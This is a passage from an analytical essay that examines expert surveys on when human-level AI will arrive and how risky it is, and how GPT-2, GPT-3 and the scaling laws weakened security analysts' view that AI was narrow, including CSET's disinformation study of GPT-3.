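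On long-run results for humanity, the median respondent gave 20% to "extremely good" and 5% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that repeated much of the earlier one. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 replied, about 20%. The survey defined human-level AI as machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. Newly contacted researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2060, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The paper came out in 2022, so most of the analysts could not have read it when they dismissed AGI risk.

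AI Impacts ran a third survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 14% because some people gave very high figures. Of the respondents, 48% put the chance at 10% or more.

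| Fielded | Replies | 50% date, all or most tasks | 50% date, all occupations | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, four groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | not asked | mean 18% (most-cited authors: 8%) |
| 2016, AAAI Fellows | 80 of 193 | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2016, machine-learning authors | 352 of 1,634 | 2061 | 2138 | median 5% |
| 2019, machine-learning authors | 524 of 2,652 | 2060 | – | median 2% |
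| 2022, machine-learning authors | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | median 5%, mean 14% |

### How far the answers can be trusted

Four out of five people invited to take the 2016 survey did not respond. If those who thought the subject silly were the most likely to ignore it, the results make the field look more worried than it was. Some sceptics did stay away from surveys of this kind. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined a later AI Impacts survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought its questions, like those of earlier years, assumed the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction.

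Two surveys checked whether the people who replied differed from those who did not. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from most-cited authors, who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than their group did, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. Grace and Salvatier's team compared 406 respondents with 399 people who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so these differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates. The comparison could not show whether the majority who did not reply were less concerned about catastrophe.

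Walsh suspected that researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's sample, and his survey found that they were. His AI experts gave a median date of 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level AI and his roboticists gave 2065, close to what Grace and her colleagues found.

The gap between tasks and occupations is more damaging. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and the two dates should be nearly the same. They were 77 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers,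 and had then been asked to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make the obstacles to automation more vivid than the phrase "every task" does. Whatever the cause, researchers gave incompatible answers to nearly the same question, and readers can't tell which answer they would have kept if they had seen both.

The phrasing of the question also changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The two questions are equivalent, but the second produced later dates in every edition of the survey. In 2023, a 50% chance was 17 years away with the first question and 34 with the second.

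Answers also depended on where people had studied. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from an Asian university gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a North American degree. An American analyst who asked only a few professors in the United States would therefore have heard much later dates than the survey average. The median for respondents from China was 28 years, which analysts who mainly studied competition with China seem not to have noticed.

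Nobody could responsibly plan around a date from these surveys. But an analyst who distrusted the surveys for these reasons could not justify dismissing the risk by citing the same experts.

### Horowitz and the best-selling book

Horowitz cited the 2016 survey to show that experts disagreed. He wrote that "only 50 percent of AI researchers" believed AI would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049, and that about 75% thought it could take until 2090.

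Both figures are misreadings. Grace and her colleagues asked 27 researchers when AI would be able to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The average of the 27 probability curves reached 50% after 33 years, in 2049. In their chart, a circle marks that year, and a bar spans the years in which the average rises from 25% to 75%. Horowitz's 2090 is presumably the far end of the bar. He mistook the probability that researchers gave to an event for the share of researchers who believed it would happen.

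An average forecast of 50% can reflect either shared uncertainty or disagreement, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose ten researchers each think there is an even chance that AI will write a best-seller by 2049. The average is 50%, and they agree completely. If instead five are certain it will happen and five are certain it won't, the average is still 50%, but the researchers are split into two camps. Horowitz described the second situation, but the figure he quoted is consistent with both.

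He was still right that experts disagreed, since the survey showed large differences between individuals and between regions. But misreading an average probability of 10% as a share of researchers makes it sound like a minority view that the other 90% think is wrong. The average means that a typical researcher, including one who expects HLMI to take half a century, may still allow some chance that it comes soon.

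Horowitz's choice of example mattered more. He mentioned novels but left out the same paper's estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, which was seven years after his article came out and well within the two decades he was writing about.

### The arithmetic over twenty years

The survey makes it possible to estimate what Horowitz left out. HLMI had a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Both work out at about 1.1 percentage points a year, so a straight line through them gives

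20 × 1.11 ≈ 22%

for HLMI within 20 years of the survey, by 2036. Horowitz's own two decades ran to 2038, which would raise this to 24%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly. Multiplying the two gives

0.22 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011, or about 1%.

In the answers about occupations, respondents put the chance of full automation within 20 years at 10%, so there is no need to fit a line to estimate it. If the same 5% applies, the combined probability is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

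| Source of the figures | Human-level AI by 2036 | Extremely bad if it comes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all tasks | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2016 survey, all occupations | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2016 dates for tasks, 2019 view of outcomes | 22% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Most-cited authors, 2012–13 | 28% | 8% | 2.3% |

The figure in the last row is probably a little high because it assumes a straight line between 10% in 2024 and 50% in 2050 and uses a mean where the other rows use medians.

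These figures are rough. The 1% is the chance that HLMI arrives before 2036 and that its long-run effect is extremely bad, which might take decades more to become clear, so it is not the chance of a catastrophe before 2036. The question also did not separate loss of control from misuse or war, so only part of the 1% is AGI risk in the sense used here. But the multiplication assumes that people who expected HLMI soon were no more worried than the rest. If they were more worried, the true figure for the group is higher.

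We can adjust for non-response in the same rough way. In 2016, 21% of those invited responded. If everyone else put the risk at exactly zero, which is surely too low, the average for the whole field would be about a fifth of 1.1%, or 0.2%.

Whether a 1% or even 0.2% risk deserves attention depends on what other risks governments prepare for. Baum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018) compared AGI with asteroids. In the 1990s Congress had NASA track large asteroids that might hit the Earth, though the odds of a collision were about one in 5,000 per century, or 0.02%. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thought the odds of an AGI catastrophe over the coming century could be one in a hundred or even one in ten. The lowest estimate above, 0.2%, is ten times the asteroid figure.

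The comparison with asteroids has a weakness that favours the analysts. Astronomers can calculate the odds of a collision from craters and orbits, and telescope searches do find asteroids. The AGI figures are opinions about a machine nobody had built, and in 2018 it was much less clear what a government would get for its money. This uncertainty is a reason to keep a research programme small and exploratory, but it is hard to use it to justify having no programme at all.

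None of this refutes what Horowitz wrote about his own subject. On the survey's figures, there was a 78% chance that HLMI would not arrive within 20 years, so he could reasonably expect narrow applications to matter most to armies in that time. He made the lesser mistake of not telling readers that the experts he cited put the chance of HLMI arriving in that time at more than one in five.

### Was "decades away" a fair summary?

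Analysts who treated AGI as distant were fairly describing the middle of expert opinion. In every survey before 2023, the median respondent thought AGI would take at least 25 years to become 50% likely, and the estimate was more than a century when the question was about automating occupations. Horowitz's remark that AGI might be "hundreds of years away" also had some support, since the median respondent in 2016 thought full automation would take 200 years to become 90% likely.

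The Congressional Research Service's "many decades" fitted the middle of researchers' forecasts but described the whole range poorly. In the latest survey of machine-learning researchers published by November 2019, the date by which they gave a 50% chance was 42 years off, but the date for a 10% chance was only six years off. Members of Congress might have treated "probably not before 2060, but with a one-in-ten chance by 2025" quite differently from "many decades". The briefing's "broad range of tasks" was also an easier test than the survey's "every task", so the survey's dates should, if anything, have been too late for the briefing's test.

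The White House committee's judgment that human-level AI was very unlikely before 2036 was harder to defend, because the committee had better survey data. A straight line through the answers of the most-cited authors gives a 28% chance by that year, and one through the answers of all 170 respondents gives 41%. There could have been good reasons to distrust the respondents and choose a lower figure, but the committee gave none. It relied instead on private-sector experts, a group that none of these surveys had polled separately.

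### "Most computer scientists"

Nobody had polled computer scientists as a whole to test JASON's claim that most of them found such fears "uninformed." The closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers, and it is more mixed than either side of the argument has usually acknowledged.

Grace and Salvatier's team showed respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system given the wrong objective will do exactly what it was asked to do and not what people wanted. They then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Seventy percent thought the problem was at least moderately important, 19% thought it was real but unimportant, and 11% thought it was not a real problem.

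But 63% of the same researchers thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, while about 8% thought it was more valuable. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was unlikely to be right. Most attendees at a machine-learning conference in 2016 would probably have agreed with the White House committee's advice to deal with current problems and leave the distant ones to researchers. Support for safety research in general was stronger, with 48% wanting society to give it higher priority and only 11% wanting lower priority.

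The 2022 survey also gave some support to JASON's word. In it, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (48%) from misunderstanding AI research. Yet the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. These answers are compatible, because a researcher can think that *The Terminator* has misled the public and still worry about a machine that pursues the wrong objective.

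Baum found the disagreement in 2018 among named scholars. Selmer Bringsjord and Drew McDermott argued that AI could not outsmart humanity, and Etzioni and Margaret Boden thought it far too early to worry. David Chalmers, Russell, Dafoe and Bostrom thought the threat could be serious or existential. Another 2022 survey asked researchers in computational linguistics whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 36% agreed and a majority, 64%, disagreed, though only 327 of 6,323 people answered. A security analyst who knew that about a third of respondents thought such a catastrophe plausible would probably not have called the idea uninformed.

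The 2016 survey results came out four months after JASON's report, but JASON could have read Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, in which the most-cited AI authors put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8% on average. In January 2017, JASON could fairly have told the Pentagon that most AI researchers thought the danger distant and unlikely, but that few of those surveyed thought it impossible.

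Security institutions could also have surveyed experts themselves. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), a study from the National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community, asked experts in government and business to rate the likelihood and impact of 47 possible conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI ability. It reported increased concern about AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives or seek influence. An analyst could have done the same work in 2017, because it relied on ordinary scenario planning, which the security world had used for decades, and did not require a large language model.

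### How the dates moved after 2022

In October 2023 AI Impacts put the same questions to a much larger group and got 2,778 replies. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the survey of the previous summer. The 50% date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

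AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new 50% date as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023.

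The 50% date for HLMI had gone from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. Almost none of the change came before 2023. Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved only from 2061 to 2060, and the date for all occupations got later. An analyst who had checked every new survey up to the summer of 2022 would have had no reason from them to revise an estimate made in 2016. Other evidence may have given such a reason, because AI systems had changed a great deal by 2022 even though the average forecast had not.

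The later surveys do not settle how worried researchers are. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam of University College London describes a poll of more than 4,000 AI researchers and reads it as showing that most are not concerned about an existential threat. Specialists in AI risk lean toward concern. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 of them judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody intervened. Their threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below extinction, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

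Surveys may also be getting worse at reaching the people who know most. The 2024 edition invited researchers who had published at any of six academic venues, where the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think company staff are probably underrepresented.

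## What GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling studies showed

The average forecast for human-level machines hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but language models improved a great deal in those years. The main results came from OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 and from DeepMind in 2022. They matter here because the analysts' case relied heavily on AI being narrow, and a program that did only one thing seemed to lead nowhere near AGI. A language model also does only one thing, predicting text, but researchers found that a program could learn many other skills by doing so.

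### How a text predictor learns other tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this for billions of tokens. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. To produce writing, a program picks a next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

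Researchers measure a model's error by its loss. For a single token this is

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If p was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 10%, the loss is 2.30. The average over a long text that the model did not train on shows how well it predicts. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among 20 equally likely words.

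In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called the machine-learning systems of their time "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Each system learned from a dataset built for one task, and the OpenAI team doubted that people could keep building a dataset for every task. But ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks. One page in GPT-2's training data quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought it somewhat better in French, "parfum". A model will predict the end of that quotation better if it can translate "perfume". Likewise, it will better predict the text that follows a question if it can answer the question, and the summary that follows an article if it can summarize.

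The paper expresses this mathematically. The error on the translations in a text is part of the error on the whole text, so a model with the lowest possible error on everything would also have the lowest possible error on the translations. No real training run reaches that minimum, so only experiments could show whether a real model would get close enough to translate anything. Radford and colleagues described their own expectation as speculation.

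The usual way of sorting AI systems would be hard to apply to a model that learned broad skills from predicting text. CNAS's 2018 primer defined narrow AI as systems whose expertise "is confined to a single domain". Predicting text is a single task, but people write about nearly every domain.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI collected the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and at least a few other users had approved. After removing duplicates, it had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. It trained four models of the same design on this text, ranging from 117 million parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It then tried them on standard tests without further training, giving each model only the text of the problem.

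One of these tests, CoQA, asks a series of questions about a passage. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of the four reference systems, even though they had trained on more than 127,000 practice questions and it had not. Another test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of the preceding text. Earlier language models got 19% right, and GPT-2 got 53%. Many of its wrong answers were reasonable ways to continue the sentence but not to end it. Filtering out very common words raised the score to 63%, a new record.

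Some of GPT-2's results were poor. It correctly answered only about 4% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's public announcement, described the model's reading comprehension and translation as "rudimentary". Still, GPT-2 translated "non-trivially" between French and English, as a later OpenAI paper noted, even though OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

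Performance rose steadily with model size on many of the tests, and even the largest model had not learned all it could from its training text. The obvious next experiment was to train a larger one.

### GPT-3 in 2020

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. It had the same design as GPT-2 apart from a technical change in how the network attends to earlier words. The researchers tested it with and without few-shot prompts, in which the user types some worked examples, usually between 10 and 100, followed by a new case to complete. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so they affect only that one answer.

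On LAMBADA, for instance, the prompt included a short passage about Alice visiting her friend, followed by an arrow and the word "Bob". Several such examples were enough to indicate that the answer should be one final word. This removed the weakness that GPT-2's researchers had used a filter to correct.

| Test | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best earlier result |
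|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63%, with filter | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, out of 100) | 55 | 82 | 85 | 91 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 4% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 | not tested | 35.8 (GPT-2) |

The best earlier systems on CoQA and Natural Questions had trained specifically for those tests, while general language models held the earlier records on LAMBADA and the Penn Treebank. On a quiz called TriviaQA, GPT-3, which could not look anything up, got 64% with no examples and 71% with several. The best comparable score was 68%, from a system that had trained on such questions and could search an index of 21 million documents.

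The arithmetic results surprised people more, because nobody had set out to teach the model to add. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 problems of each type in plain English and counted only exact answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, 98.9% of two-digit subtractions, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. To check whether it had memorised the sums, the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Its mistakes were often the kind a child makes, such as failing to carry a 1.

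The GPT-3 team invented some tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training data. When told that a "Gigamuru" was a Japanese musical instrument and asked to use the made-up word in a sentence, the model wrote one about playing a Gigamuru at home. It removed stray punctuation from the middle of words 67% of the time. On multiple-choice analogies from the American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, compared with 57% for the average applicant. When about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

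### Where GPT-3 failed

GPT-3's accuracy on longer sums fell to about 25% with four-digit numbers and 10% with five-digit ones, so it had not learned a dependable method of adding. It got two-digit multiplication right 29% of the time.

The WiC test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, but none helped. GPT-3 also did badly at judging whether one sentence implies another, and they suspected a general weakness in comparing two pieces of text.

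WiC is one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection that researchers used to compare language systems. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. The best system trained on these tasks averaged 89.0, but BERT-Large, a well-known model from 2018, averaged 69.0 after training on about 125,000 examples. An analyst could accurately report that GPT-3 was 17 points behind the best trained system, or that it had beaten a respectable one using a tiny fraction of the examples.

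The gaps were wider on other tests. On a test of reading passages that require some counting and sorting, GPT-3 got 36.5 and the best system got 89.1. On questions from English exams for high-school students in China, it got 47% and the best system got 90%. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. OpenAI's team also noticed that GPT-3 had difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

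The good results were also in some doubt. The researchers had tried to delete the test questions from the training data, but a bug left many in, and retraining would have cost too much. So for each test they removed every question that seemed to overlap with the training data, and compared the score on the remaining clean questions with the score on the whole test. LAMBADA had substantial overlap, but its clean score was within half a percentage point of its full score. They marked the results of two other tests as suspect. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, but they checked honestly and conceded that the clean questions might have been easier or harder than the rest.

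### The scaling laws

Before GPT-3, one could only guess how much a bigger model would help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the guess into a formula in January of that year. The OpenAI researchers trained many models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss of each. When a model had plenty of text to train on, its loss followed

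L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. When the builder divided a limited amount of computation C in the best way between size and training time, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.050. Such a relation is a power law, and it appears as a straight line if both axes of a graph are logarithmic. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep and thin or shallow and wide, made little difference.

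The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 multiplied the parameters by 175/1.5, or about 117. The formula then gives

117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70,

which is a loss about 30% lower. Putting the two sizes into the full formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model as big as GPT-2 and 1.6 for one as big as GPT-3. In terms of probability, the typical chance given to the correct next token rises from about 10% to about 20%.

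That was an extrapolation in January 2020, since no model in the study had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Four months later, Brown and colleagues tested it with GPT-3, extending the trend by a factor of a hundred in computation, and saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". The improvement on any given text could differ considerably from the average, though. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of older news text, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, which corresponds to a 16% lower loss. On the last words in LAMBADA, it fell from 8.6 to 3.0, which corresponds to a 49% lower loss.

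The exponents are small, and a sceptic could reasonably have emphasised that. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%. The exponent for computation is 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, makes the same point and warns that such a law is a local fit to data and may not hold everywhere. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves written that performance must eventually flatten out. Nobody had a good theory of why the law held, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) the fundamental question is still open. Such gaps are common in engineering, but without an explanation it is hard to know where the law will stop holding.

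### The correction of 2022

Kaplan's team also concluded from the scaling laws that most of any extra computation should go into a bigger model. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. Companies more or less did this, and by 2021 the largest models had all been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens despite their huge size.

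Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

in which D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small and the third is the penalty for too little training text. The cheapest way to reduce the total is to shrink both penalties together. So with ten times the computation, the model and the text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

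The earlier error came partly from how Kaplan's team measured loss. A training program usually makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones towards the end. The team used the same schedule for all its runs and treated the loss partway through a run as the final loss of a shorter one. A run planned to be that short would have made its small final adjustments and ended with a lower loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from early training, before the models had settled. Many of the models in the 2020 study were also very small.

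To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as DeepMind had used for its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
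| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three bigger models on nearly every task where the team compared them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects from law to chemistry, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Human experts averaged 89.8%. Although Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting text, it did slightly worse in a few subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

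Under the new formula, a model the size of GPT-3 should have trained on more than 4.2 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as it did. Anyone who had extrapolated from the 2020 advice would have underestimated how good a model a given budget could produce. But data was a possible obstacle, because a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone was then using. The DeepMind team also thought more text would help only if it was good. A careful reader in 2022 could have taken the new formula as a reason to expect faster progress for a few years, or as an early sign of a shortage of training text.

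### Lower loss and new abilities

Kaplan's formula predicted loss, but it gave very little guidance on what a larger model would be able to do, which is what an analyst would want to know.

Arithmetic shows most clearly that an ability can go from nearly absent to nearly reliable while the loss declines smoothly, with nothing in the curve to mark where this happens. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, the second largest with 13 billion parameters. Kaplan's formula puts GPT-3's loss about 18% below that model's. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and every other kind of problem right less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 answered two-digit sums almost perfectly and got most three-digit ones right.

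Scores on other tests, including the TriviaQA quiz and most translation tests, rose gradually with model size, while scores on WiC stayed at chance. Before training GPT-3, OpenAI could have said with some confidence how well the model would predict text, but could not have known which of these patterns its scores on any particular task would follow.

The scaling laws were even less informative about whether AGI would follow. A model with the lowest possible loss would match the statistics of what people write. That might require something close to human understanding, since some sentences are predictable only to a reader who can follow a proof or guess a motive. But such a model might also miss much of what people do, because they rarely write down how they tie a shoe or how they can tell that a colleague is upset. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that most reasoning tasks can be expressed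 in language, which is a reason to study language models but not evidence that predicting text is enough for AGI.

### The argument over scaling

Shortly before GPT-3, a group of critics compared two recent language models and found that the larger, about twice as big as the other, had improved on the LAMBADA test by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues quoted them and replied that the path was "still promising". GPT-3 was about ten times as big as the larger of those two models, or a little over three doublings. It gained 8 points without examples in the prompt, roughly 2.4 points per doubling, so the gains on this test were not shrinking. With examples, it gained 18 points.

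The critics also objected that a language model has no experience of the world its text describes, and Brown and colleagues largely agreed. They wrote that GPT-3 lacked contact with "other domains of experience, such as video or real-world physical interaction". They also noted that it had seen far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and that its training treated every token as equally important. They thought scaling pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits" and expected that developers would have to add something else, such as images, learning from human judgments, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

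It was also unclear how few-shot prompting worked. GPT-3 might have been learning new tasks from the examples, or the examples might only have helped it identify tasks it had met many times in training. Brown and colleagues could not tell which, and thought the answer probably varied by task. The ability to translate must have come from the training data, but unscrambling words or using an invented noun looked more like learning from the prompt. If learning from the prompt was rare, GPT-3 was a very large collection of familiar skills, and a security analyst would be right to think it less general than it looked.

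People who studied these models tended to expect further gains from scaling. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text, and that several expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. "Several" is vague, and people who attend such a workshop are probably more impressed by these models than most. But an analyst who assumed in 2021 that the trend was about to stop would have needed a reason, and the only recent forecast of that kind had just failed its first test.

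At least one security analyst already knew the general case for scale, since Scharre had cited Sutton's essay on it in 2019. OpenAI added a measured curve and a much larger model that fell on it.

### Was transfer still "a major hurdle"?

The technical statement by security analysts that is easiest to check appears in CNAS's June 2018 primer. CNAS called it "a major hurdle" that AI systems struggled to apply what they learned on one task to a related one. It explained that a system often loses its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting." People, by contrast, can make coffee, take a phone call and then put a toddler's shoes on.

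This was accurate when it appeared, and the primer fairly noted exceptions. Google's translation program had learned to translate Portuguese into Spanish after training only on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish pairs, and DeepMind had built a system that handled 30 tasks.

By the spring of 2019 the statement about transfer needed a qualification, because GPT-2 did several language tasks passably without being trained specifically for them. By the summer of 2020 it was wrong for a large class of tasks that people do in writing. GPT-3 avoided catastrophic forgetting because users gave it new tasks in the prompt, which left its parameters unchanged. The statement was still right about robots and physical work, and GPT-3's result on WiC showed that it did not generalize to every language task. A fair revision in 2020 would have said that transfer was a hurdle for machines that act in the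 world, but much less of one for machines that handle text.

Anyone who remembered the White House committee's 2016 list of warning signs should have noticed this change. GPT-3 did not fully meet any of the signs, but it came closest to the one about a single method replacing separate techniques. It could translate, answer quiz questions, correct grammar and do a little arithmetic, tasks that had each needed a separate program. JASON had discounted Deep Blue and AlphaGo because each was a special-purpose machine, and that reason did not apply to GPT-3.

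GPT-3 was not an AGI, and an analyst could still have given good reasons to think AGI was decades off. But the reason analysts had given most often, that existing systems were narrow, was much weaker after 2020.

### How security analysts read GPT-3

Some security researchers did study GPT-3 carefully. The best-known study came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises on technology and national security. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published by CSET in May 2021, Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues examined whether GPT-3 could help people run disinformation campaigns. Their point of comparison was Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which took a coordinated effort by hundreds of people.

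The researchers tested GPT-3 themselves instead of relying on press reports or OpenAI's description. They paired it with human operators on six kinds of disinformation work. In one test, which Vice described, they told the model to write messages from a government insider who helps readers find the truth without revealing secrets directly. They gave it six messages by "Q", the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory. GPT-3 matched the style easily and made up its own story, which fitted the theory and used its usual villains.

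Researchers who studied GPT-3's use in disinformation reached a moderate conclusion, that the danger lay in people working with machines. Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) quotes their report as saying that GPT-3 "will not replace all humans in disinformation operations" but can help them produce decent messages on a much larger scale. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported a related finding, that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 disinformation campaign.

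According to Breaking Defense (2021), CSET's researchers called GPT-3's text generation "autocomplete on steroids". That correctly describes how the model was trained, but it can mislead readers who think of the phone feature that suggests the next word, which can't be taught a new task with six examples. Andrew Lohn, one of the study's four researchers, seems to have been emphasising the model's ability rather than dismissing it. He told the same outlet that people don't usually think of autocomplete as very capable, but that with these models it "is really capable".

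Disinformation was also the main concern elsewhere. In the autumn of 2020, three months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them* reported that academics were increasingly worried before the US presidential election. It cited work by a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

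These studies examined misuse, which was the right thing to study first because GPT-3 could already write propaganda and showed no sign of acting against its operators. Unlike JASON's remark about "most computer scientists", the CSET team's conclusions rested on its own tests. The QAnon experiment also showed that a model nobody had trained to imitate Q could learn to do so from six messages and a line of instructions, a small example of the ability that analysts had said AI lacked. A security institute that wanted to follow progress towards AGI could have run the same kind of experiment on many tasks and repeated it with each new model. This would have taken modest effort, since the CSET researchers had already shown how to do it.

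### What a non-specialist could have known

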